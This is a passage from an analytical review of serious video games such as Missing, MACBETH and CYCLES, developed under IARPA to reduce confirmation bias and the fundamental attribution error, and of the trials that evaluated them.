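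1. Experts define cognitive bias and then each of the three biases, in videos of two to three minutes. They also tell stories from outside the game, including the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.
2. The player estimates how biased her own decisions were, and how they compare with the average player's. People who think they did better than others, whatever they actually did, are showing the bias blind spot.
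3. The player sees each decision again, learns whether it was biased, and gets advice on how to avoid the bias.
4. The player solves new problems on confirmation bias and finds out immediately whether her answers were right.

The second episode then begins, and the player can apply the advice to new decisions. Over the whole game, she makes eight decisions that test for confirmation bias and solves five practice problems. The practice problems cover only confirmation bias, because the team added them after an early version of the game had hardly reduced that bias. For the fundamental attribution error, she gets feedback on her decisions in the story but no separate practice.

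The stories from outside the game are meant to help players transfer what they learn to other situations. Symborski and colleagues cite research in which people often failed to apply a strategy to a new problem, even a very similar one, but did better after seeing several cases that called for it. The Iraq story shows players that the bias can matter in intelligence work.

The designers based the game on the theory that people reason in two ways, a fast, automatic "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2", and that biases arise when System 2 fails to correct System 1. Their main remedy for both confirmation bias and the fundamental attribution error was to have players deliberately consider alternatives. After the first search, for example, the player has to think of another explanation for Terry's absence. This remedy fits the results of the "DAX" and "MED" version of Wason's number task.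 According to Morewedge and colleagues, the game also teaches players to change only the suspected cause when they test a hypothesis, which solves the problem of the baker and his honey.

The same team made a sequel about the other three biases. *The Use of Theory in Designing a Serious Game* (Barton, Symborski and colleagues, 2016) describes a scene in which Terry mentions that she spends 30 hours a month on Facebook on her phone, then asks the player to estimate the average. The correct answer was 11 hours, and the game measures how much Terry's figure raised the player's estimate. Players who give biased answers get more practice problems, up to 16 in all.

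### MACBETH

*Missing* uses a mystery that anyone could follow, while MACBETH ("Mitigating Analyst Cognitive Bias by Eliminating Task Heuristics") casts the player as an analyst. According to *Mitigating Bias Blind Spot via a Serious Videogame*, the player gathers intelligence about an imminent terrorist attack and has to name the suspect, location and method before time runs out.

To counter confirmation bias, the game encourages players to delay forming a hypothesis, consider several, and look for information that could disprove the one they favour. The advice to wait would have suited the army analysts in the battlefield experiment. In real warning work, though, an analyst who waits too long to make a judgement may miss the attack.

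To learn to avoid the fundamental attribution error, players use old case files to judge how dangerous suspects are. One file might describe a man as hot-tempered and in debt to a violent group. If a player relies on the man's temper, a mentor appears at the bottom of the screen with feedback. Dunbar and colleagues give this example: "Not quite. Look for clues about the situation next time".

The designers wrote the files so that circumstances were a better guide to the threat than character, and they gave points for using circumstances. So the mentor is right within the game, but a player can do well by always choosing circumstances over character, without learning when character is informative.

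The team made several versions of the game. In one, the only consequence of a biased decision was losing points or failing a mission. In another, players also received explanations of the biases and short quizzes, and anyone who failed a quiz had to reread the definition and retake the quiz. The team also varied whether the mentors commented immediately or at the end of a scenario, 20 to 40 minutes later. Some players found the immediate comments "annoying", so the team cut some of the praise, shortened the corrections and asked the voice actors to speak faster.

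*Implicit and explicit training in the mitigation of cognitive bias* (2014) bases MACBETH on the heuristic-systematic model, which distinguishes judging by simple rules from examining evidence systematically. Another reason the team made players lose points is that people who look for bias in their own thoughts usually don't find any, so a warning to be fair can make them more certain that they already are. Losing a mission gives players evidence they can't get from introspection, and they may find it harder to dismiss.

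### CYCLES and Heuristica

*CYCLES Training Center* is a puzzle game set in a science-fiction training centre. The player goes through nine rooms, and Clegg and colleagues report that the first play took 43 minutes on average. Rooms 2, 4 and 6 deal with confirmation bias, rooms 3, 5 and 7 with the fundamental attribution error, and rooms 1 and 8 with the bias blind spot. Room 9 reviews all the material. The designers separated the lessons on each bias because people generally remember material better when they return to it after a gap. Each room starts with a short explanation, ends with a door puzzle that requires the player to use it, and leads to a quiz.

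Three "tools" are supposed to make the advice easy to remember. A set of scales stands for balancing confirming and disconfirming evidence. Goggles help players see how the situation could explain what someone did. A warning sign reminds players that they cannot see their own biases and may be biased even when they feel unbiased.

It can be hard to design a puzzle that provokes a bias. In the "Firebot" room, players test robots in an incinerator to find which kind can withstand heat. According to *Analyzing Iterative Training Game Design* (2018), the designers expected players to keep testing round, red robots after one survived, without checking whether the colour or the shape was responsible. Most players instead tried different kinds of robot, so there was little bias to correct. The designers suggest that this happened because games encourage exploration and because players had already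 learned about the bias before they reached the room.

The team moved the puzzle to the start of the game and rebuilt it. Players now saw a round, red robot pass the first test, and the game's comments encouraged them to believe that red robots were fireproof. At the end they chose between a red square robot and a yellow round one, which was the correct choice. The final version graded players' tests separately from their answer. Players whose tests had favoured the "red" theory had to repeat the room, but those who had tested it properly could move on even if they chose the wrong robot.

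The rooms on the fundamental attribution error are less satisfactory. Players find out why a robot with a human brain has malfunctioned, and the designers say the core technique is to "always select the situational explanation". Players who followed that rule would score very low on Clegg and colleagues' scale, which may explain why the average player apparently scored well below zero after the game. The rule has the same weakness as the scoring of MACBETH's case files.

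CYCLES is based on transformative learning theory, according to which people change how they act by re-examining their assumptions. The team combined this theory with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making from military strategy. The game concentrates on the orient stage, in which people interpret what they have observed through their own assumptions.

Heuristica takes place on a space station, where players diagnose patients, repair faults and judge how other characters make decisions. It differs from the other games mainly in how it chooses exercises. The software estimates how well a player has mastered each idea, on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses the estimates to choose the next exercise. Someone who understands confirmation bias but keeps misjudging other characters' behaviour can therefore spend more time practising those judgements. The approach comes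 from research on intelligent tutoring systems, which adapt lessons to each student. Its value is limited in a session of about an hour, because the software has few answers on which to base its estimates.

### What the games have in common

The four teams drew on different theories but designed fairly similar lessons. Each game names the biases, shows players examples, asks them to make decisions, corrects their mistakes, and tells them to look for other evidence or explanations. A good result for one game would therefore only weakly support the theory behind it.

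Morewedge and colleagues say that *Missing* uses all four of Fischhoff's steps. CYCLES, Heuristica and the version of MACBETH with explanations seem to use them all too. The version of MACBETH without explanations relies mostly on feedback, so its players have to work out for themselves what they did wrong.

Compared with earlier research, none of the games offers much of the fourth step, lengthy coaching. Players of *Missing* get 13 chances to practise on confirmation bias, while Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants made more than 2,000 probability judgements. A short game might still be enough, since those participants improved mainly after the first round of feedback. The games also give advice as well as feedback, which may make each correction more useful.

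The teams disagreed about which features mattered. Mullinix, Gray and colleagues (2013), in *Heuristica*, list rewards and customisation among the features they kept because these improved learning without reducing engagement. The CYCLES team found that rewards and customised characters made little difference, and Martey et al. (2017) found the same for art style and the complexity of the story. The CYCLES games improved from version to version as players spent less of their time on play and more of it on teaching and testing. But the designers changed many things at once, so they could not tell which changes had helped.

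### The comparison video

IARPA gave the teams a 30-minute film, *Unbiasing Your Biases*, to compare their games with. A narrator explains heuristics and how they can mislead people, then defines the three biases of the first phase. Actors play short scenes in which people commit each bias, and a "professor" explains what went wrong and how to avoid it. The last two minutes review the main points. Clegg and colleagues describe the film as professionally made and humorous, and say it contains the same core definitions and general advice as their game.

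The teams compared their games with an instructional video, which is a fairly demanding test, since almost any competent lesson might do better than no training at all. Symborski and colleagues regard such a video as the usual way to teach people about cognitive biases, so an agency choosing between the two would want to know whether the game works better.

The video covers only part of what Fischhoff recommended. Viewers learn what the biases are, which way they push judgement and how to resist them. They make no decisions, so they get no practice, no feedback and no personal score. A viewer can watch an actor jump to a conclusion and think she would never do that herself, and the video won't show her that she might.

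| | *Missing* | The video |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Definitions, examples and advice | Yes | Yes |
| Decisions to make | Throughout the story | None |
| Feedback and personal scores | After each episode | None |
| Practice problems | Five, on confirmation bias | None |
| Rules for testing a hypothesis | Yes | No |
| Format | One continuous mystery | Separate acted scenes |
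| Who made it | The team that also developed the bias scales | IARPA |

If players improve more than viewers, any of these differences could be the reason. The simplest is time, because an hour of almost any teaching might do more than half an hour. A 30-minute version of MACBETH removes that difference but leaves the others. Some experiments also had people play a game twice, but none showed the video twice.

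The games and the video also had different makers. Dunbar and colleagues had no say in the video and did not see it until MACBETH was nearly finished. Players of *Missing* had practised three of the six kinds of problem on its team's own confirmation bias scale. The video's makers did not have the same chance to fit their lesson to each team's questionnaire, so some of a game's advantage could come from a closer match between the lesson and the test.

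Researchers could separate some of these explanations by adding practice problems and personal feedback to the video. If its viewers then did as well as the players, an agency could train its analysts without paying for a game. If the players still did better in the same amount of time, the story or acting inside it might be helping. Clegg and colleagues say they are not claiming that games are inherently better than other training. Morewedge and colleagues think that feedback and practice probably gave their games the advantage, but say more research is needed to find out why.

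## Randomised trials run by the games' developers

The teams that built the games also ran the first trials of them. In most of these trials, the researchers measured participants' bias, randomly assigned them to play a game or watch IARPA's 30-minute video, and measured their bias again immediately afterwards and about two months later. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so if players end up less biased than viewers, the game is the likely reason. A fall in the players' bias scores is weaker evidence, because other things, such as practice with the questions, can also lower scores between tests.

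### *Missing* against the video

For their first experiment, Morewedge and colleagues recruited 278 people in Pittsburgh, with an average age of about 25. Before the analysis, they excluded 20 people who had played early prototypes and another 15 because of crashes, server errors or sessions that ran past four hours. That left 243 people, 160 players and 83 viewers. Eight weeks later, 196 of the 243 completed an online test.

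Half of the players played the whole game, and the other half played only the first round. The reduction in overall bias did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the researchers combined them. People may therefore need less than the full hour of play, although with only about 80 players in each group, the trial could have missed a modest difference. Some players got a version without the stories from outside the game, such as the one about Iraq, and this made no significant difference either.

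The researchers report the change from the first test as an effect size:

| Fall in bias since the first test (*d*) | Straight after | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias, game | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Confirmation bias, video | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Attribution error, game | 1.12 | 0.72 |
| Attribution error, video | 0.38 | 0.52 |

These *d* values are defined slightly differently from the earlier *d*, which compares a trained group with an untrained one. Judging by the test statistics in the article, the researchers divided the average change by the spread of people's changes, not by the spread of their scores. This usually gives a larger number when scores on the two tests are closely related. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20, scores on the two tests correlate at 0.7, and the average score falls by 10 points. The ordinary *d* is 0.5, but dividing by the spread of the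 changes gives about 0.65.

A *d* of this kind is easier to understand as the share of people who improved. If the changes follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.09 means about 86% of players lowered their confirmation bias score, and 0.58 means about 72% still had a lower score eight weeks later. For viewers of the video, the shares are about 65% and 60%. With no real change, about half of any group would score lower the second time by chance.

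Players were significantly less biased than viewers on both measures at both tests. The test statistics imply that, after adjusting for first scores, players finished about 0.8 standard deviations ahead of viewers on confirmation bias and nearly 1 ahead on the attribution error. Eight weeks later, the leads had shrunk to roughly 0.3 and 0.4. This comparison is the most trustworthy result in the experiment because both groups took the same tests, so any benefit from practice should have been similar.

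The players' leads shrank mainly because they lost part of their improvement while the viewers kept most of theirs. On the attribution error, viewers appeared less biased after eight weeks than on the day they saw the video. The video is unlikely to have kept teaching them, so the increase from 0.38 to 0.52 may be due to chance, practice, or some viewers not taking the last test.

### The programme's targets

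According to Bush's overview, IARPA's targets for the programme's first phase were a 50% reduction in bias immediately after training and a 35% reduction after eight weeks. The targets for the second phase, which covered anchoring, representativeness and projection, were 75% immediately after training and 65% after 12 weeks.

Morewedge and colleagues tested the sequel to *Missing* in a second experiment on those three biases. It followed the same plan, with 238 people in the laboratory and 192 at the 12-week follow-up. Their results can be set beside the targets:

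| Reduction in overall bias | Target | Game | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, straight after | 50% | 46% | 19% |
| First phase, eight weeks later | 35% | 35% | 20% |
| Second phase, straight after | 75% | 32% | 26% |
| Second phase, 12 weeks later | 65% | 24% | 19% |

The first game narrowly missed its immediate target and came within a quarter of a percentage point of the later one. The second game achieved less than half the reduction IARPA wanted at either test, because it reduced bias less to begin with and its targets were much higher. Its effect did not obviously fade faster than the first game's, since both games kept about three-quarters of their initial percentage reduction.

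The second experiment also suggests that the advantage of games is less general. The game and the video were equally good at reducing anchoring. The game reduced representativeness more than the video did immediately after training, but not 12 weeks later. It kept a significant advantage only on projection. Players of the sequel could get more practice problems than players of the first game, so extra practice did not guarantee a bigger advantage over the video. But the two experiments tested different biases, and some may be easier to teach with a video.

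In the second experiment, the overall effect size (*d*) straight after training was 1.74 for the game and 1.75 for the video, slightly higher than the 1.68 for the first game. By this measure alone, the sequel appears to have matched the original, although its percentage reduction was much smaller. A *d* can be large when nearly everyone improves by a similar but modest amount.

The percentages in the table average three biases, including the bias blind spot in the first phase, so they do not show how far confirmation bias or the attribution error fell. A percentage reduction also depends on where the scale puts zero. On Clegg and colleagues' attribution scale, a group that went from 10 to −5 would have achieved a "150% reduction" by overshooting the ideal score. IARPA's targets make sense only on a scale where zero is the lowest possible score, such as Morewedge and colleagues'.

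### Problems the game did not teach

Morewedge and colleagues make a stronger claim than that people got better at the exercises they had practised. Their confirmation bias questionnaire used six kinds of problem, of which the game taught three, and players improved on the other three as well:

| Fall in players' confirmation bias (*d*) | Straight after | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the game taught | 0.78 | 0.24 |
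| Problems it did not teach | 0.79 | 0.65 |

This improvement would be valuable if it came from the game, because an analyst who had learned to ask better interview questions might also become better at judging whether border clashes are associated with military exercises. The researchers conclude that the training generalised across domains.

The improvement on the taught problems later fell by about two-thirds, while the improvement on the untaught problems mostly lasted. This is puzzling, because people normally keep most of what they practised directly. Players may have forgotten particular techniques but kept a general habit of looking for alternatives. They may also have improved on the untaught problems for reasons unrelated to the game, such as having met similar questions twice before. An untrained group could have distinguished between these explanations, but the experiment had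 none. The viewers' scores on the two sets of problems would also have helped, but the researchers report this comparison only for players.

The game may also have taught one of the three "untaught" problems. The article lists Wason's 1968 task as untaught, but members of the team have since written that the game teaches it. The article and its supplement give different dates for Wason's two tasks, which may explain the discrepancy. If the researchers sorted the tasks by the wrong dates, they swapped a taught task with an untaught one.

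Such a swap would matter but would not invalidate the result, because two kinds of problem would still be untaught: choosing between a colourful person and a bland one, and judging whether two things go together. The researchers gave each kind of problem equal weight in the overall score. If they did the same for the untaught score, the disputed task makes up a third of it, and a large improvement on that task could have raised the average. Separate results for the two undisputed problems would show how much of the effect remains.

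Even then, the untaught problems, like the taught ones, were short written puzzles that the researchers presented in one sitting, after a lesson on the bias the puzzles were meant to detect. The results are evidence of transfer between kinds of puzzle, but an analyst would need to remember the habit weeks later, in the middle of a report, when nobody had mentioned confirmation bias.

### What changed among MACBETH's players

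The MACBETH trials were larger, and their results for the two biases were less uniform. Dunbar and colleagues describe two of them, with 508 and 558 students at two American universities. In both, the researchers compared versions of the game with each other and with the video.

In the first trial, people averaged 10.2 on the confirmation bias scale beforehand, where 28 is the best possible score. The groups then diverged:

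| Confirmation bias scale (higher is less biased) | After the last session | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Played twice, a week apart | 15.1 | 14.7 |
| Played once | 11.5 | 12.4 |
| Watched the video | 9.1 | 9.8 |

If each group started near the overall average, playing once raised the score by little more than a point, and playing twice raised it by almost five. The video apparently did not reduce confirmation bias. Scores in all three groups fell little over eight weeks, unlike those of the players of *Missing*. Even those who played twice still had plenty of room to improve, scoring 15 out of 28.

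The results for the attribution error are harder to read. Dunbar and colleagues report the average ratings of character and of the situation for everyone in the trial, players and viewers together:

| Average rating, from 1 to 11 | Before | After the last session | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 7.52 | 6.64 | 6.63 |
| Situation | 7.36 | 7.35 | 6.80 |
| Character minus situation | 0.16 | −0.71 | −0.17 |

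About 38% of the training's effect on the attribution error remained after eight weeks. The error depends on the weight people give to character minus the weight they give to the situation. This difference fell by 0.87 points after training, from 0.16 to −0.71, but eight weeks later it was only 0.33 points below where it started. People still gave character about 0.9 points less weight than before training, but by then they also gave the situation less weight.

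The training had taught people to look for situational causes, but after eight weeks they rated those causes as less important than they had before the training. The late fall in both this rating and the character rating suggests that people were giving lower ratings in general, perhaps because they answered the last questionnaire online instead of in the laboratory. If so, part of the apparently lasting fall in the character rating was not due to reduced bias.

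The game also had no clear advantage over the video on this bias. Ratings of character fell by similar amounts whichever version of the game people played, and a single 30-minute game did no better than the 30-minute video. Viewers gave the situation significantly more weight than players did. In the second trial, average ratings of character were almost identical for people who played alone (6.77), played with a partner (6.75) or watched the video (6.85).

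A conference abstract on the second trial, *Mitigating cognitive bias through the use of serious games* (2014), reports that repeated and longer play reduced both biases more than the video did. The full article, published three years later, supports this for confirmation bias but not for the attribution error. The abstract also gives 626 participants, whereas Dunbar and colleagues analyse 558 and do not account for the other 68. The later article reports the measurements in much more detail, so it is the better source.

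### Playing again, playing longer and getting feedback

For an agency that wants to use one of these games, the trials support adding a second session more clearly than lengthening the first.

The first large MACBETH trial had 703 participants. The researchers varied whether people played once or twice, for 30 or 60 minutes, and with or without explanations of the biases. According to *Implicit and explicit training in the mitigation of cognitive bias*, the game reduced bias more than the video when players received explanations and played twice. Losing points for biased decisions was apparently not enough by itself, and players without the explanations also learned less about the biases.

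In Dunbar and colleagues' first trial, doubling the length of a session made almost no difference to confirmation bias. After their last session, people who played the 60-minute version averaged 13.0 and people who played the 30-minute version averaged 12.9. Playing again a week later clearly helped. In the second trial, repeated play helped again, and people who played the 60-minute version twice had the best results. Neither length nor repetition had a significant effect on the attribution error in either trial.

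Dunbar and colleagues suggest that MACBETH is complicated, so people spend much of their first session learning the controls and can concentrate on the lesson in the second. This would explain why repetition helped, but if so, a longer first session should have helped too. The gap between sessions may itself matter, as the designers of CYCLES assumed when they spaced out their lessons.

People who came back for a second session may also owe some of their advantage to familiarity with the questionnaire. The researchers had only two sets of confirmation bias scenarios and alternated them, so these people took an extra test and saw scenarios they had already answered.

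The CYCLES trial had a similar design but separated the two biases more clearly. Clegg and colleagues assigned 335 students from three universities to play once, to play twice with 7 to 10 days between sessions, or to watch the video. They then invited everyone to take a test eight weeks after their last session. Each cell in the last two columns gives *d* straight after training and then at eight weeks:

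| Training | Students at first, and at eight weeks | Confirmation bias | Attribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game once | 123, then 65 | 0.82, then 0.31 | 1.21, then 0.62 |
| Game twice | 93, then 57 | 0.86, then 0.90 | 0.86, then 0.76 |
| Video | 119, then 77 | −0.07, then 0.15 | 0.81, then 0.53 |

A second session of the game added almost nothing to the immediate effect on confirmation bias, but it made the effect last. Students who played twice kept all of their improvement, while those who played once kept less than half. The three groups did not differ significantly on the attribution error after eight weeks, so the 30-minute video worked about as well as two sessions of the game.

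Students who played once showed a larger change in the attribution error (1.21) than students who played twice, but the average student who played once apparently went well past the ideal score of zero. The smaller change among students who played twice may therefore mean that they overcorrected less.

Two other trials fit this pattern. Veinott, Leonard and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Camera Perspective and Session Duration on Training Decision Making*, tested a 3D game from the Heuristica team. Two sessions produced more improvement than one session or the video, but longer sessions did not improve learning. Shaw, Kenski and colleagues (2018), in *Serious Efforts at Bias Reduction*, found that a 30-minute game taught people more about the three first-phase biases than the 30-minute video did, and reduced those biases more. Players liked designing their own characters, but doing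 so had no significant effect on what they learned.

Shaw and colleagues' result suggests that extra time on the lesson does not explain the games' advantage, and Dunbar and colleagues' 30-minute version suggests the same for confirmation bias. Neither trial shows whether practice, feedback or something else caused the advantage.

The timing of that feedback did not seem to matter. In Dunbar and colleagues' first trial, players did equally well on confirmation bias whether feedback was immediate or delayed, and faster feedback gave no advantage on the attribution error. Dunbar and colleagues suggest that a delay of 20 to 40 minutes may have been too short to make a difference. The result is therefore weak evidence about intelligence work, where feedback takes far longer.

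The source of the feedback did affect confirmation bias. In the second MACBETH trial, people who played alone did significantly better on it than those who exchanged intelligence with a partner, averaging 12.6 compared with 10.7. The partner was either another student or a program standing in for one. Before a player could submit a final answer, the partner had to approve it or reject it by producing evidence against it. The researchers had expected partners to help, since having to justify a decision can reduce confirmation bias.

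This is not strong evidence against asking colleagues to review each other's work. The partners were fellow students who knew no more about bias than the players they were checking, and they lacked the knowledge that an experienced reviewer in an intelligence agency would bring. Players also had to wait for their partners to respond, which may have distracted them from the lesson.

### Recognising a bias and avoiding it

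Training can give people declarative knowledge, the ability to state what a bias is, or procedural knowledge, the ability to avoid it in a task. The trials measured both, and the results suggest that one does not guarantee the other.

Morewedge and colleagues asked people to name the bias in a described situation and scored their answers from 0 to 100. Viewers' scores rose from 35 before training to 69 immediately afterwards, while players' scores rose from 36 to 59. The video was significantly better than the game at teaching people to recognise the biases, although the game was better at reducing them that same day. The video ended with a review, which may have helped viewers on the immediate test. Eight weeks later, viewers' scores had fallen to 51 and players' to 48, and the difference was no longer significant.

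Clegg and colleagues also found a difference between knowing about a bias and avoiding it. Students in all three groups learned a great deal about the definitions, with a *d* of at least 1.4 in each. The viewers could pick out the definition of confirmation bias from a list, but their answers showed as much of the bias as before. This agrees with Heuer's comparison of biases to optical illusions. An agency that checked its training with a quiz on definitions could therefore easily choose the less effective course.

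The two kinds of learning may also last for different lengths of time. Across the three MACBETH trials in *Mitigating Bias Blind Spot via a Serious Videogame*, students' ability to identify the bias blind spot improved after play and then declined over eight weeks, while the blind spot itself kept shrinking. However, all these trials used questionnaires to measure how well people avoided a bias, so even the procedural measures do not directly test how analysts reason in their daily work.

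### Who took part and who came back

All participants in the MACBETH trials were students. They were about 21 or 22 on average and did not need any experience of intelligence work to take part. Clegg and colleagues also tested only students, three-quarters of them between 18 and 20. Morewedge and colleagues recruited more widely, but most of their participants were young adults with some college education.

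Results from students could overstate or understate how well the training would work for analysts. Students are used to learning from short lessons and being tested on them, which may help them. Analysts may start with less bias on these questionnaires, and so have less room to improve, or they may resist a lesson that conflicts with how they have worked for years. But they also have more reason to care about the subject.

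Drop-out is a separate problem that mainly affects the evidence on whether the training's effects last. In Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment, 81% of players and 80% of viewers completed the follow-up, so the comparison between them remains fairly sound. The MACBETH teams kept between 73% and 81% of their participants. Clegg and colleagues kept 59%, and the loss was uneven, with 65% of viewers returning but only 53% of those who had played once.

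People who answer a questionnaire two months later may be more conscientious than those who ignore it, and may have paid more attention to the lesson. If the students who played CYCLES once and did not complete the follow-up had lost all their improvement, the average lasting improvement for the whole group would be about half of what the researchers measured among those who did complete it. This assumption is pessimistic, but the follow-up data do not rule it out.

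The tests also gave people hints that they would not get at work. A participant learns that she should balance confirming and disconfirming evidence, and minutes later she sees a list with three questions of each kind. She can guess which answers the researchers hope for, even if she would not have thought of the disconfirming questions herself. The follow-up tests have less of this problem because the lesson is less fresh, but anyone who remembers taking part will still know what the questionnaire is about.

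The games' designers helped to design these tests and write up the results. Symborski, Korris, Morewedge and Kassam, for example, co-wrote both the first description of *Missing* and the article on its trials. As a precaution, they told IARPA in advance how many people they would test, and outside researchers reanalysed their data and confirmed the results. Dunbar and colleagues also reported several predictions that failed, including those about faster feedback and partners. But reanalysing the data cannot correct for a questionnaire that happens to suit the game. That would require a test that the game's designers had neither written nor seen.

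## The independent evaluation, and what the game itself adds

IARPA had planned an independent evaluation from the start. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory led it, comparing the games on a common questionnaire that the developers had not seen. *Teaching Decision Making With Serious Games* (Rhodes, Kopecky and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies from the evaluation. They compared the games with IARPA's teaching video and with a video unrelated to bias. The people who watched the unrelated video served as an untrained group, which most of the developers' trials lacked.

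### Five games on one test

In the first study, people played one of five games or watched one of the two videos. The games were *Missing*, MACBETH, CYCLES, Heuristica and a fifth called *Enemy of Reason*. The three that beat the teaching video straight after training went on to the second study, which covered other biases. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, summarise the results:

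| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 301 | 325 |
| Games | 5 | 3 |
| Games that beat the teaching video straight after | 3 | 2 |
| Games that beat it later | 4, after eight weeks | 0, after 12 weeks |

In the first study, all five games and the teaching video reduced bias straight after training. The games' advantage there is better evidence than the developers' own results, because no team could have fitted its lessons to the questionnaire, even by accident.

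The counts in the table are weak evidence about which game is best. With seven groups, the first study had about 43 people in each if the evaluators divided them evenly. If all five games put their players 0.5 standard deviations ahead of the video's viewers, a comparison between groups of that size would reach statistical significance only about six times in ten. On average, about three of the five games would then significantly beat the video, and chance would determine which ones. The change from three games to four after eight weeks could also be due to chance.

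The second study is less favourable to the games. It had about 65 people in each group, enough to detect a lead of 0.5 about four times in five, so it is unlikely that all three games still had a lead that large after 12 weeks. The study could easily have missed a lead of 0.2. The three games had also been chosen because they did well in the first study, and some of them had probably been lucky. Games chosen this way tend to do worse the next time, even if they have not changed.

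Rhodes and colleagues' participants played only once, and a second session might have preserved the advantage. Korteling and colleagues describe a separate 191-person trial of a CYCLES game about anchoring, representativeness and projection. People who played it twice were still less biased than viewers of the video after 12 weeks.

### The questionnaire

The evaluators used a questionnaire called the Assessment of Biases in Cognition. Gertner, Zaromb and colleagues describe its development in *The Assessment of Biases in Cognition* (2016), a 245-page technical report for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Gertner and Zaromb also co-wrote the evaluation, so they had an interest in the questionnaire working well, but not in any particular game doing best.

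Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, explains that Gertner's team listed the forms each bias can take, then used several tasks to cover them. For confirmation bias, they used one of Wason's tasks, a task about searching for information, and a task about weighing evidence. The scales used by the CYCLES and MACBETH teams were narrower, measuring only information search.

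The breadth seems to have had a cost. According to Berthet, the scales for the other biases were acceptably consistent, but the confirmation bias scales were not. This is unsurprising if confirmation bias is really several habits, since a person who searches well may still weigh evidence badly. But low reliability also makes a training effect harder to see:

measured *d* = true *d* × √reliability

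If training has a true effect of 0.6, the measured effect will be about 0.54 on a scale with a reliability of 0.8 and about 0.42 on one with a reliability of 0.5. A weak result on the confirmation bias questions could therefore mean that the training failed or that the questions measured the bias poorly. Gertner's team also found that people's anchoring scores on one occasion poorly predicted their scores on the next. If the anchoring questions added mostly noise to the second study, they would have made any advantage of the games harder to detect. Berthet regards the whole instrument as exploratory.

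### What a single total hides

Rhodes and colleagues added the bias scores together and compared the totals instead of analysing each bias separately. The two studies followed the two phases of the Sirius programme, so the total in the first study presumably combines confirmation bias, the attribution error and the bias blind spot. Korteling and colleagues leave the attribution error out of their list of the biases in the total, although their table counts it in both studies.

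They suggest that the evaluators used a total to gain statistical power, since they had so many groups to compare. If scores on three biases are unrelated and equally spread out, adding them triples the average lead but increases the spread only by the square root of three, or about 1.73. A game that leads the video by a small 0.3 standard deviations on each bias would then lead by 0.9 ÷ 1.73, or 0.52, on the total, a medium lead that is easier to detect.

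But a game that led by 0.9 on the bias blind spot and by nothing on the other two would get the same total, 0.52. An agency that wanted its analysts to weigh evidence better could use the first game but would waste its money on the second, and it couldn't distinguish them by the total alone.

The assumption that the scores are unrelated is realistic. Clegg and colleagues found almost no relationship between confirmation bias and the attribution error before training, and Berthet reports that measures of different biases generally correlate weakly. There is little sign that people have a general proneness to bias, so the total doesn't measure one.

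Results differ on which bias games reduce more than video does in trials that report the two separately. Martey, Shaw and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Power of Game Lessons*, compared four versions of CYCLES with the video in a trial of 480 students. The games did better than the video on both biases immediately after training, but eight weeks later they did better only on the attribution error. In Clegg and colleagues' earlier trial, students who played twice had a lasting advantage on confirmation bias instead. In Shaw and colleagues' trial, according to Korteling's review, the game did better than the video only on confirmation bias. A combined score for both biases could have shown an advantage for the game in all three trials and hidden this difference.

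The evaluation therefore supports the fairly general claim that one session with a first-phase game tends to reduce bias more than the video does. It does not establish how much of that advantage comes from reducing confirmation bias or the attribution error.

### Improvement from taking the test twice

The people who watched the unrelated video also improved. They were less biased eight weeks later than straight after watching it, which Korteling and colleagues attribute to practice with the questions. This improvement was smaller than the one the games produced.

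This affects how to interpret the developers' results, many of which are reductions in bias from the first test. If players improve by 15 points and untrained people improve by 5, the game accounts for only 10 points. The difference between players and viewers is a more reliable figure.

Practice may also explain why some viewers seemed to improve after the lesson. In Martey and colleagues' trial, the video had no effect on confirmation bias at first, but the viewers who returned eight weeks later had improved by a *d* of 0.35. The researchers suggest that viewers needed time to absorb the ideas. But Rhodes and colleagues' untrained group improved over the same period without training, so practice is a simpler explanation. Drop-out may also have contributed, since fewer than half of the viewers returned.

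The CYCLES team's check had found no practice effect, but it involved only 20 people, who did mathematics problems between the two tests. The spread of their scores suggests that practice could have lowered confirmation bias by four points without the team noticing. The games in Martey and colleagues' trial lowered it by about 12 points, so practice of that size would explain about a third of the fall. A gap of eight weeks also gives people time to think about the questions.

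The team also checked whether taking a first test made people learn more from the game, and found no sign that it did among 35 players. This is reassuring, because if the first test had prepared players for the lesson, the game would work less well in an agency that did not test its staff beforehand.

The effect of practice seems to vary from bias to bias. In an experiment reported in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning* (Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2020), 74 people took two tests with a five-minute break between them and no training. They improved on representativeness (*d* = 0.37) but not significantly on anchoring or projection. Practice may also affect confirmation bias and the attribution error differently, and we could not see that difference in Rhodes and colleagues' totals.

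### Why the video taught definitions better

The games reduced the biases more than the teaching video did, but the video was better at teaching people to define them. Morewedge and colleagues had found much the same, and so did Yoon and colleagues. In the latter study, people who watched the video scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than players at recognising which bias a person in a story had shown.

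The likely reason is that people learned what each lesson had them attend to. The video focused on definitions and examples. Players heard definitions too, but spent much of their time searching rooms and making decisions. Tests of bias also involve decisions, so players had already practised something close to the test, while viewers had to work out for themselves how to apply the definitions.

Learning definitions may still be useful. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, people who became better at recognising biases also tended to reduce their own bias more. The correlation was .26 among players and .42 among viewers, and the untrained group showed no such relationship. Knowing what a bias looks like may help people notice when to use a remedy, but the correlations could also arise because attentive people learn more of everything.

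### The same lesson without the game

An educational game usually differs in both content and format from the lesson it is compared with. Martey and colleagues cite three large meta-analyses, of 39, 65 and 69 studies, which found that games taught better overall than other methods. But they also cite an experiment by McQuiggan and colleagues (2008), who put the content of an educational mystery game into a PowerPoint presentation. People learned most from the PowerPoint and least from the version of the game with the richest story.

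Poos, van den Bosch and Janssen (2017), in *Battling bias*, made a similar comparison for confirmation bias and the attribution error. They divided 80 people into four groups of 20. Two groups played a murder case in a commercial Sherlock Holmes game, and the other two read the same case as a text with all the dialogue and scene descriptions. One group of players and one group of readers also received training.

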